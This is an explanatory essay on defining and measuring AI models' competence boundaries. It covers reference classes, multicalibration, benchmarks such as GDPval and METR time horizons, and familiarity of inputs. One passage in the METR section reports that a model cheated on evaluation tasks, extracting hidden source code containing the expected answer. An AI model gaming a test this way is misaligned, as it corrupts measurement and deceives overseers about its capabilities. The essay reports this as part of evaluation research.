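| Blurred photo | 100% | 0% |

A sharp photo of a common medicine belongs to both "sharp photos" and "common medicines". Neither class needs further division, and neither contains the other. This objection is weaker than the collapse because the two classes must have the same rate. If nothing else affects the rate among sharp photos, then sharp photos of common medicines have the same rate as all sharp photos. By the same reasoning, they have the same rate as all photos of common medicines.

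The collapse has an exact counterpart in the schema for a competence boundary, which encloses every request x on which a model M succeeds with probability at least t under conditions C. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, that probability is either 0 or 1. For any threshold above zero,

B(M, C, t) = { x : M succeeds on x under C }

This boundary is a list of the requests the model answers correctly. It is perfectly accurate, but nobody can tell whether a new request is on the list without already knowing the right answer.

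The boundary is less trivial if the outputs vary from run to run. The tester could submit the parent's exact message and photo 200 times and find, say, that 170 answers are right. But a pharmacist would have to check those answers, and once the pharmacist has worked out the dose, the parent no longer needs the model. A boundary can be useful before the answer is known only if it groups the request with others.

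### Measuring over similar requests

One way to form the group is to take requests similar to the one in hand. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan summarise an argument of this kind by the philosopher Buijsman (2023). Buijsman holds that for a belief to come from a reliable process, the process only needs to be reliable over a local range of circumstances. A measure of similarity determines that range, which must be large enough that the success is not accidental.

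The argument starts from image recognition. Nearly every possible grid of pixels is meaningless static, so an image recogniser that must always name an object will get nearly all of them wrong and is unreliable over the full range of inputs. Yet people can surely form justified beliefs from its output when they give it ordinary photographs. If so, justification depends on reliability over a smaller range of inputs. Buijsman doesn't think dividing processes more finely would solve the problem, partly because someone who simply accepts whatever the system reports is using the same process each time.

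Buijsman restricts the range to inputs similar to the actual one and outputs with similar content. For the parent, that means similar photographs and questions. If the model answered "5 ml", the range should also include other cases where it gave that answer and cases where it should have but didn't. This has a clear advantage over using the model's overall score, because an answer about a medicine label is no longer judged by failures on upside-down photos of buses or correct answers about English spelling.

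It is hard to say how far the range extends. If it is too narrow, luck can look like skill. Someone who adds instead of multiplying gets 2 × 2 right, and so looks perfectly reliable over a range that contains only that problem. If the range is too wide, it includes the static again. Buijsman considers using the conditions under which developers trained the system, but training data may leave out ordinary situations. The designers' intentions don't settle the range either, because systems can turn out better or worse than their designers expected. That leaves a judgment that the range should be reasonably large, but not too large.

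Similarity is even harder to measure for text than for photographs, where one can at least measure how much the pixels have changed. Counting changed letters would be a poor measure, because changing "mg" to "ml" in the parent's message alters only one letter but may completely change the correct answer, while translating the message into English changes nearly every letter without affecting the answer. A useful measure would have to reflect what makes a request hard for the model, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the boundary.

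### Consistency across many groups

Roth and Tolbert separate two versions of the reference class problem instead of looking for the one right group. The individual problem concerns a single prediction, while the problem "at scale" concerns a rule that makes predictions for many cases. They believe that data can largely solve the problem at scale but not the individual one.

Their cases are people, and the outcomes are events such as dying within a year or returning to hospital. The method also works if we take requests as the cases and "the model answers correctly" as the outcome. We then need a forecaster, meaning a program that looks at each request and gives the probability f(x) that the model will get it right. For a group of requests S, the forecaster is consistent to within ε if

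| average of f(x) over S − actual success rate on S | ≤ ε

A forecaster that meets this condition for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, is multicalibrated with respect to that list. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 2018 in research on algorithmic fairness.

To see how it works, divide the tester's 1,000 medicine requests into four kinds.

| Kind of request | Tests | Right answers | Right answers the forecaster expects |
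| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child's dose, photographed label | 40 | 28 | 31 |
| Child's dose, no photograph | 160 | 148 | 145 |
| Photographed label, other question | 60 | 53 | 50 |
| Neither | 740 | 711 | 714 |

Suppose the list contains three groups: all medicine requests, children's doses and photographed labels. The forecaster predicts 31 + 145 = 176 right answers for children's doses, 31 + 50 = 81 for photographed labels and 940 for all medicine requests. All three totals exactly match what the tester found. One set of predictions therefore agrees with success rates of 88%, 81% and 94%, and nobody has to decide which rate is the real one.

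For requests like the parent's, however, the forecaster overestimates the chance of success. It predicts a 77.5% chance (31 out of 40) for a child's dose from a photographed label, but the actual rate in the tests was 70%. The forecaster could still be multicalibrated because that combination was not on the list.

A second forecaster might predict the actual rate for each of the four kinds. Its predictions would also be consistent with all three groups on the list, but they would disagree with the first forecaster's. On the requests where one forecaster's prediction is higher than the other's by more than ε, their average predictions also differ by more than ε, so the actual success rate can't be within ε/2 of both. With enough data, measuring that rate shows that at least one forecaster is wrong, and by how much. In the example, the two disagree by 7.5 points on children's doses from photographed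 labels. The tests show a 70% success rate on those requests, so the first forecaster has to change its prediction.

Each correction reduces the forecaster's squared error, the average of (f(x) − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here the reduction is the group's share of requests times the square of the mistake, or 0.04 × 0.075² = 0.000225. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the two forecasters nearly agree on almost every request. In Roth and Tolbert's example, both forecasters start with a squared error of at most 0.1 and must end up within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases. Leaving out constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points, which is practical for a widely used model.

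Multicalibration therefore removes much of the arbitrariness from a large set of predictions, but only for groups that are common enough to measure. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups on the list, but it also grows as the rarest group gets rarer. Measuring a success rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence can take about 385 marked answers. If one request in 10,000 is of the parent's kind, a random sample would need nearly four million requests to include that many. A tester could write such requests instead, but would need to know beforehand that the group mattered.

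Agreement between forecasters doesn't settle the individual case either, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge. Of the 40 tests on children's doses from photographed labels, ten were in Portuguese. Nine of those ten answers were right, compared with 19 of the other 30 (63%). Ten tests are too few to show whether Portuguese makes a real difference. Methods that attach error ranges to predictions have the same limit. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2026) note in *CLEAR* that a guarantee that holds for a particular input, not just on average, requires strong additional assumptions.

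Some researchers conclude that reliability is inherently relative. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe a forecaster as calibrated if certain tests cannot distinguish the world it predicts from the real one. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further, arguing that calibration is always relative to a class of tests and that reliability does not refer to a "metaphysical ground truth".

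*A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a longer essay by Verma, explains the underlying idea as a betting game. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 77.5% should be willing to buy or sell, for 77.5 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. An opponent called the Sceptic looks for bets that make money. In the medicine example, a Sceptic who can bet only on children's doses as a whole, or on photographed labels as a whole, breaks even against the first forecaster. A Sceptic who can pick out the 40 requests that involve both sells a ticket on each, collects $31, pays out $28 and keeps $3. The forecaster's reliability therefore depends on which groups of requests the Sceptic can bet on.

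Claims about a domain are much clearer in these terms. "Reliable on medicine" means that predictions of the model's success hold up against a stated list of groups, and someone else can add a group and check again. But this leaves open who writes the list, so a provider that never tests photographs in Portuguese can truthfully report that its predictions passed every test.

### Letting the purpose decide

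Perhaps the person who needs the answer should choose the class. The philosopher Mark Heller argued in 1995 that no fixed rule could pick the right type of process, and that none is needed because context determines the type. Ernest Sosa had suggested a few years earlier that the relevant types are those that a community can usefully generalise about. Conee and Feldman grant that context is sometimes enough. In their example, Jones has three ways to start an old car: rolling it downhill in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before turning the key. Only the first two usually work. If Jones lists all three, jump-starts the car and remarks that the process was reliable, everyone knows which type Jones means.

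Most conversations don't come with such a list. When Jones says that Smith knows there is a maple outside, Jones may have no type of process in mind. A speaker can also have the wrong one in mind. Suppose Jones sees Smith glimpse a bird in poor light and name the species. Jones dismisses this as a guess, but Smith had recognised the song. A parent could make the same mistake by assuming that the model reads the small print on a label when it recognises the box. The parent would then look for success rates on legible labels instead of the relevant rate, which is the one on familiar brands.

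These objections are more serious for a theory of knowledge than for a competence boundary. Whether Smith knows that the tree is a maple shouldn't depend on what Jones is thinking. But a claim about a model's competence is usually made to inform a decision, and whoever makes the decision can say which requests it covers. If a clinic is deciding whether to let parents send in photographed labels, the relevant class is the labels that parents will send.

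The purpose has to be that of the person who will rely on the answer. Otherwise, a company that wants to sell the model in Brazil could use its own purpose to justify quoting the 96% for Portuguese.

Purpose gives less guidance for a single decision. The parent wants to avoid giving the child the wrong dose, but that is no reason to prefer the ten Portuguese tests to the 40 tests on children's doses from photographed labels. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable data. This rules out "medicine" as too broad, but somebody still has to decide how much data is enough, and two narrow classes may only partly overlap.

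Sometimes the parent doesn't need to choose a group. If the possible harm justifies a threshold of 99%, the rate for every measured group that contains the request is too low, so the parent should ask a pharmacist. For a request where 60% was good enough, every measured rate would support using the model. The choice of group changes the decision only when the threshold falls between the rates, as it did at 90%.

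## Defining the boundary by tasks

One way to draw a competence boundary is to list types of work and test the model on each. A model then counts as competent at a task if its success rate on that task reaches the threshold t:

B(M, C, t) = { T : P(M succeeds on T under C) ≥ t }

The boundary now encloses tasks T instead of single requests x, with success on a task averaged over its requests as before. This settles the reference class problem by stipulating that the reference class is always the task, but someone still has to decide what the tasks are.

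### Where the lists come from

Most task lists are benchmarks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model, one of the strongest of 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. At a threshold of 90%, the model is competent at the mathematics but not at operating a computer.

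Benchmarks are a skewed sample of work because their designers choose tasks with current models in mind. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, acknowledged in January that it mostly builds tasks models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two.

Occupational databases start from jobs instead. The best known is O*NET, in which the US Department of Labor describes occupations and the tasks they involve. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 6,648 O*NET tasks that were at least partly text-based. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

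The answers scored 7 or higher in 60% of cases, 8 or higher (as good as an average worker) in 49.7%, and 9 (better than an average worker) in 27%. Counting 7 or higher as a success, average success rates for the 22 job families ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. With a threshold of 50%, 21 of the 22 families lie inside the boundary, and with a threshold of 70% none do. These figures pool strong and weak models, the newest from 2025, so they don't describe the boundary of any single model.

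### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) combines a list of occupations with tests built from professional work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total earnings, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks are digital. Experienced professionals turned their own work into 30 test tasks for each of the 44 occupations, or 1,320 in total. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. An expert takes seven hours on average to complete a task.

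Other experts from the same occupation then compared unlabelled deliverables from people and models on 220 of the tasks. The best model in this 2025 comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

A win rate also differs from the success rate in the definition. A 50% win rate means that a model's work is about as good as an expert's, but it doesn't show that either is good enough to use. If both contain the same serious error, the comparison may end in a tie, which counts in the model's favour. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so it would be hard to use their verdicts to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 99% one.

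Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject this way of choosing tasks. They call it a mistake to build a benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Their benchmark covers eleven domains, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on it in November 2026. Someone who read both benchmarks as lists of what AI can do would conclude that a model from 2025 nearly matched professionals and that the best model of late 2026 fails at almost everything.

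### METR's time horizon

METR condenses its results into one number for each model, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a given rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

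1. METR assembles tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 of them, which take people anywhere from a second or so to more than 20 hours.
2. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times per task. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on expert judgment.
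3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and the program marks each run as a pass or a fail. The time that the agent takes doesn't matter.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has two adjustable numbers, h and β. If d is the length of a task, then

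P(success) = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^β)

When d equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for d gives the longest task that a model completes with probability t:

d = h · (1/t − 1)^(1/β)

Take Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the analysis implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. A slope of 0.6 roughly reproduces this:

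d = 12 hours × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.6) = 12 hours × 0.099 ≈ 71 minutes

| Success threshold | Longest task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

On the same curve, a four-hour task has a 66% chance of success and a 40-hour task still has 33%, so success does not drop sharply at 12 hours, where it reaches 50%. The task length for 50% success is about 2,100 times the length for 99% success. For the contracts with a constant risk of error on every page, the ratio was only 69. A model that might fail even on short tasks has a much flatter curve, so its boundary depends far more on the chosen success threshold.

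The lower rows of the table are calculated rather than measured. METR thinks measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length. If 2% of the tests were faulty, even a perfect model would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

The 80% figure is disputed too. In its March analysis, METR found that other reasonable curves could as much as double it for recent models. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, argues that it should be about a tenth as large, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

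Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the few failures on trivial tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

### Horizons in 2026

The headline horizon estimates rose quickly during the year, and so did their uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. On METR's private tasks alone, the model's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the difference from the headline estimate mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

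METR has warned on its web page since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

In June, it also became unclear what should count as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR excludes runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

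In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Relaying reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

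METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more certain than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters more for a competence boundary, which depends on the length of the horizon, than for forecasts, which mostly need the growth rate.

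### Whether length can mark the boundary

In a January note, METR warns against using a horizon as a rule for delegation, such as giving the model everything that takes a person less than an hour and keeping the rest. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and their lengths reflect how long a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge would take, so an experienced employee might finish the same work much sooner.

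Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A one-hour rule based on programming would have been far too optimistic for visual computer use or making coffee.

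Task length sometimes barely predicts success. In the O*NET tests, a tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate from 60% to about 53%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate from METR's original data, the same increase would lower it to about 34%. They think the main reason for the difference may be that METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers. In about half the job families, including legal work, they found no statistically significant link between length and success.

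A flat curve makes the horizon nearly meaningless as a boundary, because a small improvement in the model changes it greatly. If a model's success rate on tasks of a certain length rises from 60% to 65%, its 60% horizon becomes about 1.6 times as long on METR's slope, but more than six times as long on the O*NET slope. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate.

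Nguyen and Fithian found that even among METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts its difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, although it is a good predictor over the whole range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The November update showed another gap between work that a program can grade and work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

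Records from inside a company support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use agents. The agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the slope from the worked example should complete about 83% of three-hour tasks. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

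Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A horizon measured on one list of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to performance on another. The gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the companies' tasks are different and messier. Length can help to mark the boundary within one fairly uniform kind of work, where someone has checked that longer tasks are harder for the model, but it can't replace a list of the kinds of work.

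### Splitting and merging tasks

The number of tasks a model can do depends on how finely we divide the work. Suppose a list of accounting work has ten tasks and a model passes six of them. If we split one of those six into ten smaller tasks and the model passes them all, the same model now passes 15 of 19 tasks, or 79% instead of 60%.

Weighting each task by the hours people spend on it solves this part of the problem. The ten pieces together then count as much as the original task, so the model's score doesn't change.

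Merging tasks does more damage, because it changes whether the model passes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call this amalgamation and give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. If a model gets each sum right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the exercise about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). With a pass threshold of 90%, the model passes on single sums but fails on the exercise, although the exercise requires no more skill in arithmetic.

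METR rules out the crudest merging of short tasks into long ones by requiring each task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a thousand one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system counts as one long task, because each repair reveals problems that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. The rule is harder to apply to a tax return, which one firm might give to a single accountant and another might divide among a team.

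Someone delegating work can define one task as whatever the model does between receiving the work and having someone check it. Suppose a tax return has six stages and the model gets each right 95% of the time. An accountant who corrects every stage before the next begins is delegating six tasks, each with a success rate of 95%. One who checks only the finished return is delegating one task with a success rate of 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Both figures are correct, and the boundaries differ because the accountants check the work at different points.

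### Averages and single requests

A model's average score on a task is a poor guide to whether it will succeed on a particular instance. Zhou and colleagues use the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored 79.8% on the AIME, an American mathematics examination. Nobody can estimate from this score how likely the model is to solve a particular problem, even if they know the problem is very easy or very hard. The score also doesn't reliably predict how the model will perform on other mathematics benchmarks.

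The errors might be spread over all the questions or always fall on the same few, as with the two models that translated contracts. METR's data suggest that real models are often closer to the second pattern. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across 26 models, a model's repeated runs of the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

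A success rate of 80% may mean that the model almost always fails on a fifth of the requests. Running it again on those requests will seldom help, so the user needs to know which ones they are.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose replacing the single average with a curve:

ψ(h) = average success on tasks of difficulty h

Two models with the same average success rate can have very different curves of success against difficulty, if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. METR plots this kind of curve, using human time as the measure of difficulty. A user can then see the success rate for tasks about as difficult as their own, which is more informative than the overall average if the measure of difficulty is good. Demand-level scales, which rate how much of each capability a request requires, are an attempt at a better measure.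 As Gans showed for benchmark averages, even an accurate overall score misleads a user whose mix of work differs from the test's.

### Work that nobody has tested

Most uses of a general-purpose model have no benchmark. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which its researchers had wage data. It leaves out tasks that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The O*NET tests are much broader, but they have at most two examples of each task, put all the necessary information in the prompt and limit answers to 700 words. A housing association that wants a model to answer tenants' complaints in its own case system, for example, won't find a benchmark score for that task.

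Estimating a model's score on one kind of work from its score on related work is risky, since Mertens and colleagues found that the relationship between task length and success doesn't carry over from one job family to another. Filling the gaps with new tests takes a lot of expert time. For GDPval, experts made nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks for every model. Those 1,980 comparisons per model took more than an hour each on average, which adds up to about a year's work for one person.

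The number of tests also limits the thresholds that anyone can verify. Suppose that graders had marked each GDPval task simply as a pass or a fail, and that a model passed all n tasks for an occupation. With 95% confidence we could then rule out success rates below

0.05^(1/n)

Passing all five public tasks in an occupation would establish a success rate of at least 55%, and passing the full set of 30 would establish a rate of at least 90%. To establish a rate of 99%, the model would need about 300 passes in a row, roughly the number of tasks METR says it would need in each range of task lengths.

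### Statements people can act on

Despite these problems, people assign work by task. The manager of the housing association has to decide whether the model should draft replies to complaints. Knowing that it has a 40-hour horizon in software, or a high level of verbal reasoning, doesn't settle that. The manager would be much closer to a decision after learning that the model drafts acceptable replies to repair complaints 95% of the time when a caseworker supplies the file, because that specifies the work, the standard and the conditions.

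The lack of a public benchmark matters less for a decision of this size. The association could give the model randomly chosen old complaints and ask caseworkers to mark the replies. If all 29 replies in a sample of 29 passed, the association could be 95% confident that the model's success rate on complaints of that kind was at least 90%. If it decided beforehand to allow one failure, it would need 46 cases. To show a success rate of at least 99%, it would need about 300 cases without a failure, which is a lot of marking but possible for an office that handles thousands of complaints a year. The result would apply to new complaints only as long as they resembled the old ones.

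## Defining the boundary by the distribution of inputs

Some researchers define the boundary by how closely an input resembles those in the model's training data or tests. They consider the model competent on similar inputs.

An input distribution D describes how often each kind of input occurs. If p(x) is the probability of a request x under D, the familiar requests are

F(D, τ) = { x : p(x) ≥ τ }

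where τ is a cut-off that someone has to choose. The applicability domain of a chemical model is a region of this sort. Nothing in the formula mentions success, so F matches the competence boundary only if the model succeeds often enough on familiar requests and too rarely on the others. The attraction of the definition is that one can check whether a request is familiar without knowing the right answer.

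### A bound on error in a new domain

If new requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, the test score is a fair estimate of the success rate. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) limits how far the success rate can fall when the distribution changes. Its theorem covers programs that give yes-or-no answers, such as a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then applied to a new user's.

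They define a domain as a pair, consisting of a distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the right label for each input. Two users are therefore different domains if they receive different mail, or if they receive the same mail but disagree about what is spam. The bound is

ε(new) ≤ ε(old) + ½d + λ + sampling allowance

where ε is the filter's error rate in each domain. The other terms depend on the family of filters from which the training procedure picks. With invented figures, they might look like this:

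| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε(old) | Error rate on the existing users' mail | 2% |
| ½d | Largest change, from one domain to the other, in how often two filters in the family disagree | 8% |
| λ | Error rates in both domains, added together, of the filter for which this sum is lowest | 3% |
| Total | Highest possible error rate on the new user's mail, before the sampling allowance | 13% |

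The 8% could come from two filters that disagree on 5% of the old mail and 13% of the new. The 3% could come from a filter that gets 1% of the old mail wrong and 2% of the new. Call that filter the compromise. The proof takes three steps:

1. Whenever the trained filter is wrong about one of the new user's messages, either the compromise is wrong too or the two filters disagree. The compromise is wrong on 2% of the new mail.
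2. The two filters disagree at most 8 points more often on the new mail than on the old.
3. On the old mail they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 2% + 1% of messages.

The error rate on the new mail is therefore at most 2% + 8% + 3% = 13%.

The sampling allowance covers the error in estimating d from a limited number of messages. It grows with the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its filters can label in every possible combination. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 messages from each domain, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 20 percentage points, more than the other terms put together. With a VC dimension of a billion, getting it down to 100 points would take roughly 900 billion messages from each domain. A ceiling above 100% rules nothing out, so the theorem gives no usable number for anything as flexible as a large language model.

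It does show that a measure of familiarity can miss a change in the correct labels. Suppose the new user receives the same mail as everyone else but wants the newsletters, a tenth of all messages, that the others call spam. Then d is zero, because the inputs are the same. But any filter must be wrong about each newsletter in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 10%. Nobody could discover this from the messages without the new user's labels.

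A large d weakens the guarantee, but it isn't evidence that the filter will fail. The filter may still work well on mail that looks nothing like the old mail.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Ben-David and colleagues also describe how to measure the difference between two collections of inputs by training a classifier to tell which collection each input came from. If the best classifier does no better than guessing, the divergence is 0. If it errs on 10% of each collection, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, out of a maximum of 2.

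An out-of-distribution detector makes a similar judgment about a single input. It scores how unfamiliar the input is and flags it if the score passes a cut-off. The score may be based on how low the input's estimated probability is under the training data, or on how far its internal representation is from those of known examples. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions other signals, such as a language model's uncertainty about each token (a word or piece of a word) and whether an image model changes its answer when someone slightly alters the picture.

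Even a decent detector raises many false alarms if unfamiliar requests are rare. Suppose a provider sets the cut-off so that 95% of familiar requests pass, and the detector then flags 80% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests are unfamiliar, the detector flags 80 of those and 495 familiar ones, so about six in seven flags are false. Even a correct flag only means that the request is unfamiliar, and the model may still answer it correctly.

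### What counts as familiar

For the spam filter, "the training data" means one collection of emails, but developers train a general-purpose model on different data in several stages. They typically start with an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, then use examples of instructions and good responses, and then people's preferences between answers. They also train many recent models on tasks with checkable answers, so these models learn partly from their own successful attempts.

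Wang and colleagues therefore define familiarity separately for each training stage. A coding request in an odd format may be similar to the web text but unlike the instruction examples. If the model fails on it, the model probably had trouble following the instruction, and more knowledge of programming wouldn't help. This refinement is sensible, but it replaces one distribution with several, and someone has to decide which one matters for the request.

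Outsiders usually can't compute any of these measures of familiarity, because most training data is private. Even a developer with all the data would have to choose what to compare. Hardly any request of a hundred words has occurred before word for word, so nearly every one is unfamiliar by exact wording, but nearly all are familiar by topic because the web covers almost every topic. Measures of textual similarity fall between these extremes, but predictors of success built on them do poorly on new benchmarks.

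A request can closely resemble a model's training data and still depend on a fact that the data does not contain. For example, a question about yesterday's election result can be worded exactly like thousands of training questions about earlier elections. Wang and colleagues point out that adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply a fact that is missing from the data used for the adjustment. The model can still get the election result from a search tool.

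### Ciphers and common tasks

The best-known evidence that familiarity matters comes from older models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that systems trained to predict the next word of internet text would do better when a task is common in that text and when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even where probability should make no difference.

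One of their tests used the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "how" becomes "ipx". Decoding works the same way for every shift, but people use some shifts more often than others. Beginners' examples use 1, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences for each of these three shifts and less than 3% for each of the other 22. When asked to decode one sentence with a shift of 12, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The original sentence was about something that was not exactly planned from the beginning.

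Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| GPT-4's task | Common version | Rare version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetically: 80% | In reverse: 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | × 9/5, + 32: 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |

Sorting numbers served as a check. People mention ascending and descending order about equally often online, and GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other, so reversing an order was not itself the difficulty.

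The common formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 got two thirds of the answers wrong, even though this must be one of the most familiar calculations on the web. It also did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, although 13 was by far the most common shift in the public sample of web text that the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of shifts, but no one outside OpenAI could check.

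The probability of the answer mattered as well. For a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences, but only 13% of sentences whose words the researchers had replaced with unlikely ones and then shuffled. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) · P(answer)

A cipher has only one correct decoding, so the last factor should be irrelevant. It matters if the model has learned the cipher imperfectly. Suppose the coded text fits the right sentence nine times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in English. The odds are then 20 to 9 in favour of the wrong sentence. (The researchers don't claim that the model carries out this calculation, only that its errors look as if it did.)

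Models trained to reason step by step closed much of the gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy. But it still did better when the correct answer was more probable, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Differences between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list much better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

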